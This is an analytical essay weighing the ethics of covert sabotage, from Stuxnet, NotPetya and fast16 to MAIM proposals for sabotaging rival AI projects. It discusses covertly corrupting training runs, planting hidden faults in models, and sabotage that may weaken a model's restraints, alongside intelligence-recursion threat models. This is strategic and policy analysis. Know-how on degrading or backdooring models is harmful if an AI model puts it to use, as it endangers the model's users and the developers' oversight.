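The journalist Kim Zetter recounts in *Countdown to Zero Day* that VirusBlokAda discovered the worm while investigating why computers in Iran kept crashing and restarting. Those crashes show that the code could disrupt computers it was supposed to leave alone. Nobody knows how many others had the same problem, because few owners would have traced an unexplained restart to the worm.

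Clean-up costs are the most widespread harm, and no one has published a total. ICS-CERT expected most ordinary computers to be fairly simple to clean. On those with Siemens software, the removal tool could leave traces behind, and ICS-CERT advised owners to decide with Siemens whether to rebuild the machine completely. If cleaning each of the roughly 40,000 infected computers outside Iran cost between $50 and $500, which is only a guess, the total was between $2 million and $20 million.

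### Discrimination and proportionality

The case that Stuxnet was unusually discriminate rests on its configuration check, which confined the destructive part to a single plant. In the New York Times in January 2011, Langner called Stuxnet "a marksman's job". A bomb that hits the wrong building destroys it, but a copy of Stuxnet in the wrong factory did nothing to the machinery. Farwell and Rohozinski thought that Natanz was a valid military target and that the property infected elsewhere was not. Someone who accepts this can still argue that Stuxnet attacked only Natanz, because the Tallinn Manual defines a cyber attack under the law of war as an operation reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. A harmless infection does not meet that definition.

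The defence works less well in peacetime. The law of war tolerates some harm to bystanders because armies cannot fight without causing any, but the United States was not at war with Iran or Indonesia. In *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross, D'Ascanio (2015) asks whether attackers have a duty to take precautions in peacetime. If the law of war does not apply, the attackers cannot rely on its tolerance for harm to bystanders and have to meet ordinary standards. Many countries, including the United States, make it a crime to plant harmful code on somebody else's computer.

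Infecting a bystander's computer is a wrong even when nothing breaks. If a detective secretly copied your house key and walked through your kitchen every night to watch the neighbour, he would wrong you even if you lost nothing and never found out, because you have the right to decide who enters your house. Stuxnet's makers intruded further than the detective. The worm hid itself from the computer's owner, sent details of the computer to a foreign server and let the attackers install whatever they liked.

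The attackers also wronged other people. Parts of the worm carried digital signatures from two Taiwanese companies, Realtek and JMicron, that marked them as legitimate software. Symantec thinks somebody stole the signing keys from the companies' premises. The worm also exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not fixed. While the attackers kept these flaws secret, all Windows users, including those the worm never reached, remained exposed to any criminal who found them.

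Defenders can answer that these wrongs are small and the stakes were high. Ordinary morality allows small wrongs in emergencies. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example, a hiker breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. The hiker acts rightly but owes the owner for the furniture. If Stuxnet was justified in this way, its makers owe something to the companies that paid to remove it, and they cannot pay without admitting what they did. Farwell and Rohozinski asked what relief countries with collateral damage might obtain, but none is known to have obtained any.

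The attack was proportionate only if the likely gain, a delay of some months, justified the harm to bystanders. The actual harm was an unknown number of crashes and a modest clean-up bill, which most people who thought the delay worth having would accept. But planners have to judge by the risk, and small risks add up when a worm infects many machines. If a fault in the code caused a serious accident on one infected machine in 10,000, then 100,000 infections would cause about ten accidents. Some of the infected machines were in power stations and chemical plants, where one accident could kill people. The makers tested the payloads on real centrifuges, but they could not have tested the worm on every kind of industrial system it eventually reached.

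### NotPetya

Langner warned in 2013 that other attackers need not be as restrained as Stuxnet's makers. He estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, and suggested that its makers had taken legal advice. An attacker who wanted the victim to know, or cared less about collateral damage, could do without both. The makers of another sabotage program, fast16, showed more restraint than Stuxnet's and built it not to leave its target's network.

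In June 2017 attackers took over the servers of a small Ukrainian software company and used them to send its customers malicious code, which became known as NotPetya. The code spread automatically through each network it entered, scrambled the data on the computers and demanded a ransom, although paying did not bring the data back. It spread abroad through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. According to Fortune (2018), the Danish shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million, replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers.

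The White House put the total damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. Published estimates for six of the biggest victims, including the drug company Merck ($870 million) and FedEx ($400 million), add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the total comes from losses that are harder to trace. In Pennsylvania, NotPetya reached the two hospitals and dozens of offices of the Heritage Valley health system. Staff lost access to patient histories and laboratory records, and the clinical system was down for a week, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

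Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the NotPetya malware in February 2018. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that NotPetya had infected Russian computers too, but this is weak evidence of innocence, since the attackers may have lost control of it. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020).

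Stuxnet and NotPetya both reached their targets through a trusted supplier, then spread along ordinary business connections into countries that had no part in the conflict. On a bystander's computer, Stuxnet checked the setup and usually did nothing, whereas every successful NotPetya infection caused a malfunction and usually damage. Even at the higher guess of $20 million for cleaning up Stuxnet outside Iran, NotPetya cost about 500 times as much.

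Defenders of Stuxnet can fairly object that another government's recklessness does not count against it, just as the firebombing of cities does not make a precise raid on a missile depot indiscriminate. But premise 3 is a claim about sabotage in general, and it holds only when the makers want to spare bystanders and know the target well enough to write code that recognises it. A government in a hurry, or one with poor intelligence about a rival's equipment, may want to spare bystanders but lack that knowledge.

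An error in self-spreading malware is also harder to contain than a fault in a bomb. A faulty guided bomb may hit the wrong building, but the air force can ground the rest while engineers find the cause. An error in Stuxnet's configuration check would have been in every copy, including those in power stations that its makers did not know it had reached.

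## Sabotage of an AI project and who would be harmed

Premises 2 and 3, on delay and harm, began as claims about a uranium plant, but MAIM depends on both also being true of AI. MAIM predicts that states will sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. Its developer sets those numbers by training, which means running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips sit in data centres, and similar chips run the finished model for its users. An attacker can target the buildings, the chips, the weights or the people, and each choice harms different bystanders.

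### What MAIM's authors propose

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder that a state climbs when milder steps fail. Near the bottom, insiders or hackers quietly degrade a rival's training so that the finished model performs worse than its makers hoped. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to cause little diplomatic trouble. Open cyberattacks and kinetic strikes are higher up, and threats against targets unrelated to AI are at the top. To limit the harm, the researchers want companies to build data centres far from cities and governments to learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

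Stuxnet's makers hoped that Iran would never know about the sabotage. MAIM is meant to make developers expect it, so that nobody starts a project that rivals would attack. Ideally, no attack happens. But the threat deters only if the attack would work and the attacker would go through with it, so the questions about Natanz apply here too, and a government that makes the threat must be ready to defend carrying it out.

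### Knowing when a project has become dangerous

An attack is necessary only if the danger is real and nothing milder would remove it. At Natanz, inspectors could count the machines and weigh the uranium, so the dispute was about Iran's intentions. No international body does the same for AI laboratories, so a rival has to guess at both their progress and their intentions.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that these guesses will often be wrong. He points out that spies can watch chips and data centres, but that better algorithms may matter just as much and are harder to see. Senior officials in Washington said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with far less money and equipment than American companies used. A government might also see a rival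 stockpiling chips and conclude that the rival was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

Arnold worries about how a frightened government would handle this uncertainty. The government may lose its independence for good if it overlooks a dangerous project, which looks worse than the retaliation it risks by attacking a harmless one. It therefore has reason to attack on thin evidence, and its rival, knowing this, has reason to attack first.

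*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that there may be no clear threshold to watch for. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, even if its developers didn't intend that. Models also improve after training, as developers refine them and give them tools, and even the developers cannot predict by how much. A careful rival could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade states to accept inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

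Others doubt that enough would be at stake. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could get decisively ahead, given that the United States and China were only months apart.

In September 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety answered several of these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that there is a line, which they call an intelligence recursion, where AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. A country that reached it first could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have suggested that they would answer a sufficiently destructive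 cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable".

A vague line can deter, but it does not help a government show that a particular attack was necessary. The word "reasonable" works in law because a court applies it after hearing both sides, but under MAIM the state that feels threatened would decide alone, on secret evidence.

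The reply about timing also limits when sabotage can be justified. If recursive self-improvement takes years, the threatened state has time to negotiate, so an early attack would not be a last resort. If it takes days, no foreign government will see it in time. Sabotage is easiest to justify in between, when the danger is visible and a few months remain.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that states would spy on each other's projects, misjudge them and attack them even if nobody had proposed MAIM, because the race for superintelligence creates the danger. That is a good reason to expect sabotage, and perhaps to draw up rules for it, but it does not justify any particular act of sabotage. To justify one, they rely on the claim that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, so disrupting it is self-defence. This is premise 1 applied to AI. They compare such disruption with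 American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, but this is a weak precedent because Stuxnet was itself preventive.

### How much time sabotage would buy

The durability objection is that an AI project can recover from sabotage more easily than Natanz could. Each centrifuge that Stuxnet wrecked reduced Iran's limited stock. But an AI developer can copy a model's weights in minutes and store the copies elsewhere, and its researchers remember how they trained the model.

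According to MIRI, developers follow a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good version. Code that destroys chips would do little better, because the chips in a large project may differ and belong to several companies, and the operators could switch off the power once they noticed. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the crisis exercises Abecassis had seen, in which players act as governments, the two sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Progress slowed, but neither sabotage nor missile strikes ever stopped it.

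Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage may not end a project, and say that it doesn't need to. They want to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can check on each other reliably. In the meantime, a mild attack would warn a rival that others are prepared to go further, and would force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If states reserved their strongest threats for the riskiest methods, developers would also have a reason to choose safer ones.

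Delay may also be worth more in a race than it was at Natanz. Suppose one country is four months ahead and sabotage delays it by five months. It is now a month behind and has no lead to use to dominate anyone. The country that overtakes it then becomes a target too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this as an advantage of mutual deterrence, because both sides slow down, though it considers a permanent halt implausible. MIRI responds that a few months' delay will not make a government give up if it expects either to dominate the world or to be dominated.

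Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviewed the debate in December 2025. He estimated that if China came to expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless, there was about a 60 per cent chance that it would take steps that delayed American AI by at least six months. The steps he lists range from cyberattacks to missile strikes and nuclear weapons, so only part of that 60 per cent applies to cyberattacks.

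The list also includes frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers. If a project's most durable asset is what its researchers know, an attacker has a motive to kill them when cyber sabotage doesn't delay the project long enough. The killings of Iranian nuclear scientists are a precedent.

Critics and defenders of MAIM disagree most sharply about how heavily AI projects should be protected. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. If a state does so anyway and refuses to negotiate, they would take this to confirm its hostile intentions. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to a race should want companies to stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can watch and disrupt them without missiles. According to *Against racing to AGI*, once projects can resist covert sabotage,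 only the threat of missiles may be left, and deterrence may become dangerously unstable.

But companies have innocent reasons to protect their data centres, including the threat from criminals, spies and, since March 2026, drones. After Iran struck data centres in the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates began considering underground ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A rival that treated a protected data centre as proof of a bid for dominance would often be wrong. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, instead recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that a country could withstand an attack and feel less pressure to strike first.

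### Fast16

Nobody has publicly documented the sabotage of an AI training run. The closest known precedent is fast16, a program about as old as Stuxnet that falsified the results of scientific software. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, one of which mentioned fast16. That October somebody uploaded a copy of fast16 to a public malware-scanning service. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found the copy in 2019 and spent years trying to decipher it before he and Vitaly Kamluk succeeded with the help of AI. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that they had concluded the program dated from 2005 and tampered with high-precision calculations.

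A month later Symantec's *Fast16* identified the software. The Fast16 malware altered the results of two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. It interfered only with simulations that Symantec judged could have no purpose except designing a nuclear weapon.

Fast16's target was very probably Iran. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* quotes David Albright, whose institute also studied the damage at Natanz, as saying that the timing and the focus on uranium point to Iran, although he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The makers compiled the code on 30 August 2005, weeks after Iran announced it was withdrawing from its agreement to suspend enrichment. No government has admitted making Fast16, but the article says the United States, Israel or another ally probably did.

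According to Albright, engineers would test a sound design on the computer and get false results indicating that it had failed. They would change the design and test it again, and the new design would seem to fail too. Running the test on a colleague's machine would not help, because fast16 spread through the internal network. SentinelOne described the aim as "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". Albright thought the deception would waste time and resources and lower morale.

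It is unclear how well the sabotage worked. Symantec found that fast16 could tamper with up to ten versions of the software, and that its makers had added support for an older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers noticed something odd, blamed the new version and went back to the old one, and the attackers followed them. Symantec thinks an expert might have spotted inconsistencies in the false results, and does not rule out that the tampering sometimes worked the other way and made a bad design look good.

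An error that makes a flawed design look successful is more dangerous than one that makes a working design look like a failure, because engineers may go on to build the flawed design. Albright highly doubts that any wrong calculation reached real equipment and caused an unintended explosion, because engineers who think a design has failed go back to the computer.

Fast16 seems easier to defend than Stuxnet in one respect. A centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel, but simulating a warhead has no civilian purpose. That does little to settle whether the attack was necessary. According to the 2007 American estimate, Iran had stopped its weapons work two years before the date on the code. Israeli and German intelligence believed that Iran had started again in 2005, and Albright thinks research continued on a much smaller scale, using only computers. So the attackers may have been sabotaging a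 programme that had mostly shut down.

### Deaths at the site

As far as anyone knows, Fast16 shows that someone can corrupt research without hurting bystanders. Whether someone could do the same to an AI project depends on how much a data centre resembles a weapons laboratory or a centrifuge hall.

A data centre contains nothing as dangerous as the toxic gas in a centrifuge hall or the fuel in a reactor, and it needs few staff for its size. If it is also far from a town, as the MAIM paper recommends, a missile strike at night might kill a handful of people or nobody. Using code instead would therefore save fewer lives at the site than it would at a chemical works, and the more closely companies follow the siting advice, the fewer it would save.

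Cyber sabotage's remaining advantage over a military strike is a lower risk of a wider war, which is where nearly all the deaths in Iran occurred. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. Delaney thinks China may fear fierce retaliation for striking American soil, whereas states already routinely carry out cyberattacks on each other. The case for cyber sabotage of AI projects thus depends less on who would be harmed in the building than on how the other government would react.

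### The customers

Attacks on data centres also affect their customers, as the war of 2026 showed. On 1 March, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company had confirmed that drones "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike close to another in Bahrain had damaged it. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that all three went offline. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes this as possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centres in a war.

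The outage interrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that it also affected government bodies. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that around 60 AWS services went down. The strikes damaged the data centres directly, and water from firefighting ruined some equipment.

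Cloud companies guard against accidents by dividing each region into separate zones, so a customer with copies in two zones can lose one and carry on. After the strikes, AWS said in a notice reproduced in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* that two of its three zones in the Emirates were significantly impaired, and that some services in the third had suffered because they depended on the other two. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the standard precautions failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

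The disruption lasted for months. Drone attacks interrupted the Bahrain service again in late March, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). The database company MongoDB, which runs its service partly on AWS, told customers that their systems in Bahrain could not operate, move to another region or restore from backups. In *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), MongoDB marked the incident as resolved in September but acknowledged that it was still going on.

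In the same month, AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirates' three zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes permanent losses in both countries. The worst harm therefore fell on customers who had kept everything in one place.

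Haranas mentions no deaths or injuries at the buildings, which fits the idea that such strikes kill few people but does not prove it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. The military runs an unclassified version of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, on AWS, and has not said whether the strikes affected it. The strikes also harmed people who had no part in supporting the military, such as those in Dubai who could not pay for groceries.

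A MAIM strike on a shared data centre would do the same kind of harm that Iran did, although Iran was not trying to stop an AI project. The reported failures did not include hospital systems, but a hospital that kept its records in a shared data centre could lose access to them, as the Heritage Valley hospitals did during NotPetya. Training AI in separate buildings would reduce the danger, but computing capacity is scarce, as one executive told Haranas, and companies short of it have good reason to use the same chips for research and for paying customers.

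Cyberattacks can also harm a data centre's customers. An open cyberattack that shuts down a data centre cuts off the same banks as a drone strike would. The operator may be able to restart undamaged machines sooner, but NotPetya destroyed data in many countries without damaging any buildings. Only covert sabotage that interferes with one training run and leaves the rest of the data centre working is clearly better for customers than a missile strike.

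### Finding one project among many

Covert sabotage of an AI project has to target the right training run. Stuxnet could identify Natanz by its unusual setup, but data centres around the world use similar chips and software, and a company training a dangerous model may use the same equipment as one training a model to read X-rays.

Fast16's makers could target an activity rather than a unique configuration, because a warhead simulation is measurably different from a car crash simulation. AI training offers no such clear difference. If MIRI is right that dangerous abilities emerge from general improvement, a model that could automate AI research might look, during training, much like one meant only to write software. An attacker would have to identify the project by who was running it, which would require detailed, up-to-date intelligence from inside the company.

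Keeping such intelligence current is hard. Fast16's makers apparently had to track up to ten versions of software that anyone could buy, while AI developers write much of their own software and change it constantly. An attacker who falls behind may miss the target, or may loosen the check that identifies it so that it matches more systems. That could spoil the work of universities and companies that had nothing to do with the rival's project. If the code spread through a supplier that many developers share, as NotPetya did, it could reach developers in several countries at once.

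### Errors that stay in the model

The harm at Natanz was mostly limited to the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke. A corrupted AI model still works, however, and its makers may release it to people who rely on it for medical advice, software or legal research. Sabotage that only makes the model less capable gives these users less help than they could have had, but errors that nobody notices may do real damage. An attacker may be unable to make the model less capable without also introducing some of these errors.

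Fast16 raised this problem less, since its victims were a small group of weapons engineers and its false results were meant to keep them from building anything. But an AI company is under commercial pressure to release what it has trained, and some of its users may live in the attacker's own country.

Premises 2 and 3 are in tension here again. If MIRI is right that developers would notice interference, the developers would go back to an earlier version, so few users would be at risk but the attacker would gain little time. If the developers did not notice, the sabotage could last much longer, but their users would rely on a faulty model. An attacker who wants a long delay from hidden corruption must therefore hope that the developer's safety tests miss it.

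Sabotage might even increase the danger it is meant to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, warns that a developer could lose control of a very capable system. Training gives a model its abilities, but it also shapes whether the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An outside attacker who disrupted training could hardly be sure of weakening the abilities without weakening those restraints too.

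Delaney mentions that a rival could insert hidden faults into a model, or get some of the same effect by only claiming to have done so. The owner might then not trust the model with the military tasks that a bid for dominance depends on. A false claim doesn't damage the model or directly harm its users. But if the owner already uses the model in hospitals or power stations, it must either withdraw the model, which would do some harm to the people it serves, or keep using it without knowing whether the claim is true. The bluff would stop working once the owner had checked the model thoroughly and found nothing.

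### One project attacked both ways

Suppose a company is training a model in a remote data centre, and a rival government believes the company is close to a recursion. Two thirds of the chips are used for the project, and the rest serve outside customers, including a payments company and a hospital group. The rival can fire missiles at the data centre or quietly degrade the training. The figures that follow are invented.

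The missiles kill 15 technicians and destroy most of the chips. The company has copies of the weights elsewhere but needs a year to replace the hardware. If the rival uses code instead, there is a four in five chance that the company notices, goes back to an earlier version and loses two months, and a one in five chance that it releases the faulty model.

| Who bears the harm | Missile strike | Code, found before release | Code, not found |
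|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 15 killed | None | None |
| The data centre's customers | Lose service; some lose data | None | None |
| The model's users | None | None | Wrong answers, some of them dangerous |
| The company | Loses its chips and a year's work | Loses two months' work | Loses its users' trust, and perhaps more time |
| People in both countries | 10 per cent risk of war | 1 per cent risk of war | 1 per cent risk of war |

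Suppose the released model answers 20 million medical questions a day, and the corruption adds one dangerous answer per million. That is 20 a day, or 2,000 if the fault goes unnoticed for 100 days. If one in 50 leads to a death, 40 people die. Since the company misses the fault only one time in five, the expected toll is eight deaths, compared with 15 for the missiles.

The risk of war matters far more. If a war would kill 10,000 people, that risk adds 1,000 expected deaths for the missiles and 100 for the code, bringing the totals to 1,015 and 108. Code is much better by this measure, but it also delays the project much less. If each cyber operation delayed the project by two months, the rival would need six to match the missiles, and expected deaths would rise to 648. The company and its government would probably grow angrier and more careful with each attack. If the risk of war averaged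 1.6 per cent per operation instead of 1 per cent, six operations would cause 1,008 expected deaths, about the same as the missile strike.

The two attacks also kill different people. The technicians worked on the project, although in peacetime that does not make them legitimate targets. The 40 patients had no part in it and could live anywhere the company sells its model. Their doctors would have little reason to suspect sabotage.

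## Attribution and who answers for covert sabotage

The families of the patients in that invented case would have nobody to complain to, because neither they nor the company would know that a foreign government had tampered with the model. Premise 4 is that the harm sabotage avoids is at least as great as the harm it does by weakening accountability and setting a precedent. A government that bombs a plant can rarely hide it, so it has to give reasons. Stuxnet's makers have given no reasons in the sixteen years since the worm was discovered.

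Attribution can rest on technical evidence that connects the code to other code or to the people who wrote it. It can also be a political judgement, in which a government decides to name a culprit, perhaps based on secret intelligence. Britain and the United States did this when they blamed Russia for NotPetya. Only an open admission commits the attacker to defending what it did.

### Who built Stuxnet

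In 2015 Kaspersky Lab described the tools of a hacking team it called the Equation Group, which most researchers now identify with the National Security Agency. The group had used two of Stuxnet's secret Windows flaws in an earlier worm, and Kaspersky concluded that the two teams were either the same or close partners. A shared flaw proves little by itself, since Stuxnet also attacked one that the Conficker worm and some Chinese hackers were using. Shared code is better evidence, and after the Shadow Brokers leaked Equation Group tools in 2017, outsiders could compare them with Stuxnet directly. In 2020 the researcher Facundo Muñoz presented findings suggesting that the Equation Group had supplied at least one of the pieces of code Stuxnet used to break into Windows.

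This points to an American contribution but doesn't show who ran the operation or who else took part. Guerrero-Saade, who later helped decipher fast16, and Silas Cutler concluded in 2019 that at least four teams had worked on the different versions. The technical evidence of Israeli involvement is thinner. A number in the code, 19790509, matches 9 May 1979, the date Iran executed Habib Elghanian, a prominent Jewish businessman. Symantec warned readers about such clues because attackers would want to implicate someone else.

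Officials have hinted at a role in Stuxnet, which lets them take credit for the sabotage without having to defend it. In May 2011 Gary Samore, the White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, told PBS he was "glad they are having trouble with their centrifuge machine", and that the United States and its allies were doing all they could to complicate matters for Iran. The Daily Telegraph reported that a video shown at a retirement party for Gabi Ashkenazi, the head of Israel's armed forces, had included Stuxnet among his successes.

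Sanger's 2012 account is still the fullest. He relied on current and former American, European and Israeli officials who insisted on anonymity. They got the story of the worm's escape partly wrong, but people who took part in an operation are much less likely to be mistaken about which countries ran it. They may have had political reasons to talk, since 2012 was an election year and Republicans accused the White House of leaking the story to make Obama look tough. The Washington Post published a similar account a day later, also from unnamed officials.

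Neither government has confirmed any of this, but the United States opened a criminal investigation into the leak, which implies the story contained real secrets. Investigators focused on General James Cartwright, who had helped present the plan to Bush as head of Strategic Command. In 2015 The Washington Post reported that the case had stalled, partly because a trial might force the government to confirm the operation. In 2016 Cartwright pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his conversations with reporters, but he denied being the source of the story. Obama pardoned him in 2017. No American official is known to have been taken to court over the sabotage itself.

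The evidence that the United States built Stuxnet with Israel's help would convince most historians but probably not a court, at least about Israel's role. Too much of it comes from anonymous sources.

### The Dutch engineer

A third state, the Netherlands, may have taken part without its ministers knowing. In 2019 Zetter and the Dutch journalist Huib Modderkolk reported that its intelligence service, the AIVD, had recruited an engineer to get inside Natanz on behalf of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. They described the engineer as Iranian, but in January 2024 Modderkolk's newspaper, de Volkskrant, identified him as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman who lived in Dubai and often worked in Iran.

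According to de Volkskrant, the AIVD recruited van Sabben in 2005, and he brought the worm into the plant with water pumps. Langner objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA from 2006 to 2009, declined to confirm the story about the pumps, saying the information was classified.

Some published accounts date the sabotage to 2007, and others to about two weeks before van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident near Dubai on 16 January 2009. The earlier date fits a sample of the worm submitted for scanning in November 2007. Both dates fall within the two periods when, according to Albright's institute, Natanz was using more gas than it should have, so the plant's records do not help decide between them.

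Van Sabben cannot have delivered the speed payload in its known form, because its makers compiled it in June 2009, five months after his death. If he delivered anything, it was probably the pressure payload. That would fit Langner's inference, published in 2013, long before anyone named van Sabben, that the attackers made the worm more contagious because they had lost touch with whoever carried it in. The match is suggestive, but Langner was reasoning from the code and had no evidence about any particular person.

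De Volkskrant reported that the AIVD knew it was helping to sabotage Iran's programme but not that the weapon was a new kind of code, and that nobody had told the Dutch cabinet or parliament. If so, the Netherlands helped to carry out what the Tallinn Manual's researchers unanimously considered an act of force, and no elected Dutch politician had approved it. Intelligence officers may have kept the operation secret to protect their agent, since every extra person who knows adds some risk. But Dutch ministers answer to parliament for what the AIVD does, and they can't do that for an operation they don't know about.

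### What secrecy costs

The United States has also had to answer for open attacks on Iran. In 1987 and 1988 the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf, and Washington reported the attacks to the UN Security Council as self-defence. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice. In 2003 the court rejected the American justification but awarded Iran nothing, because the attacks had not broken the trade guarantees in the treaty Iran sued under. That treaty remained in force until 2019, and Iran used it to sue over frozen assets in 2016 and over sanctions in 2018, but never over Stuxnet. A Stuxnet case would have required Iran to prove who was responsible, and perhaps to reveal more about Natanz than it wanted to.

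Immanuel Kant argued that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it would fail as soon as its author announced it, a test that seems to condemn this kind of secrecy. A defender can answer that the test applies to policies, so a government may announce a policy while hiding the operations. Police forces, for example, publicly defend using undercover officers without identifying them. But in 2009 the United States had not announced a policy of sabotaging other countries' nuclear plants, so voters could not accept or reject one.

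Secret oversight can partly substitute for public accountability. American law requires the president to approve covert action in writing and to inform the intelligence committees of Congress, or at least their leaders, so a few legislators may have known about Stuxnet. But they could not have objected in public, and they do not represent people in other countries whose computers were infected, such as office workers in Indonesia.

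Bystanders whose computers were infected had no one to claim compensation from. In 2010 ICS-CERT, part of the US government, advised companies on how to remove the worm, which another part of the government had apparently built. ICS-CERT's staff probably did not know its origin.

Innocent people can also take the blame. One official told Sanger that Iran had fired people over the failures at Natanz. In October 2010, days after Iran acknowledged the worm, its intelligence minister announced the arrest of several "nuclear spies". Little is publicly known about who they were or what they did. The following April, an Iranian general accused Siemens of helping the attackers. Bombing the plant would not have made anyone suspect its engineers of bad workmanship, so this harm is specific to sabotage that deceives its victims.

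### What secrecy buys

The political scientist Austin Carson makes the best case for secrecy in *Secret Wars* (2018), arguing that rival leaders often keep each other's secrets because both want to limit the conflict. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American ones in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew but kept quiet, because the public might have demanded war with the Soviet Union if it had found out. A victim who does not have to name the attacker can hold back without looking weak.

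Israel's 2007 raid on the Syrian reactor followed much the same pattern. Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018, Syria said the planes had hit an unused military building, and Syria did not retaliate. This supports Carson's argument, but it also shows that some air strikes share the advantage of secrecy with cyber sabotage.

Iran's first response to Stuxnet also partly fits the theory. In November 2010 Salehi blamed "Westerners" without naming a country, and he and Ahmadinejad both played down the damage. In April 2011 Gholam Reza Jalali, the general who accused Siemens, blamed the United States and Israel and called for legal action. Iran is not known to have responded militarily.

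Iran had other reasons for restraint, however. The damage was modest and mostly over by the time Iran discovered the worm, and Iran would have done badly in a war with the United States or Israel. Iran did not attack after Jalali's accusation, which suggests that doubt about the culprit was not its main reason for restraint. Carson could reply that a state can still choose not to retaliate when the attacker never confirms the accusation.

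Two killings in 2020 are a better test. In January, the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, the Iranian general who ran the Revolutionary Guards' foreign operations, and announced it within hours. Five days later, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. In November, attackers killed the nuclear scientist Fakhrizadeh with a remotely operated machine gun. Israel said nothing, and Iran blamed Israel but fired no missiles. The difference fits Carson's argument, though it may instead reflect Soleimani's far greater importance.

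Secrecy did not prevent other kinds of response. Iran raised its enrichment to 60 per cent within days of the 2021 explosion at Natanz, for which nobody had admitted responsibility. Most of the cyber attacks on American and Saudi targets that analysts attribute to Iran came after Sanger's story in June 2012, but new oil sanctions that summer could also explain the timing.

On this evidence, secrecy probably makes a war less likely, though nobody can measure by how much. In the rough formula for expected deaths, it lowers q, the chance that sabotage starts a wider conflict. Since q × W, the expected deaths from that conflict, can easily be the largest term, even a small reduction in q could outweigh the clean-up costs and the unjust dismissals combined.

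But secrecy helps avoid escalation only while the crisis lasts, and Stuxnet's makers have treated it as permanent. Israel's admission in 2018 shows that a government can keep quiet while retaliation is likely and explain itself later. A government could also compensate injured bystanders through a fund that pays to clean up malicious code, whoever wrote it. Neither step would have required Bush or Obama to say anything in 2010, so the need to avoid escalation doesn't excuse the lack of any account today.

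### Threats from an unnamed attacker

Mutual sabotage between AI rivals is meant to deter, and a threat deters a government only if the government knows who is making it and believes they would carry it out. Hidden sabotage like Stuxnet does not deter anyone, because a developer that blames a failed training run on faulty chips will buy better chips and keep training.

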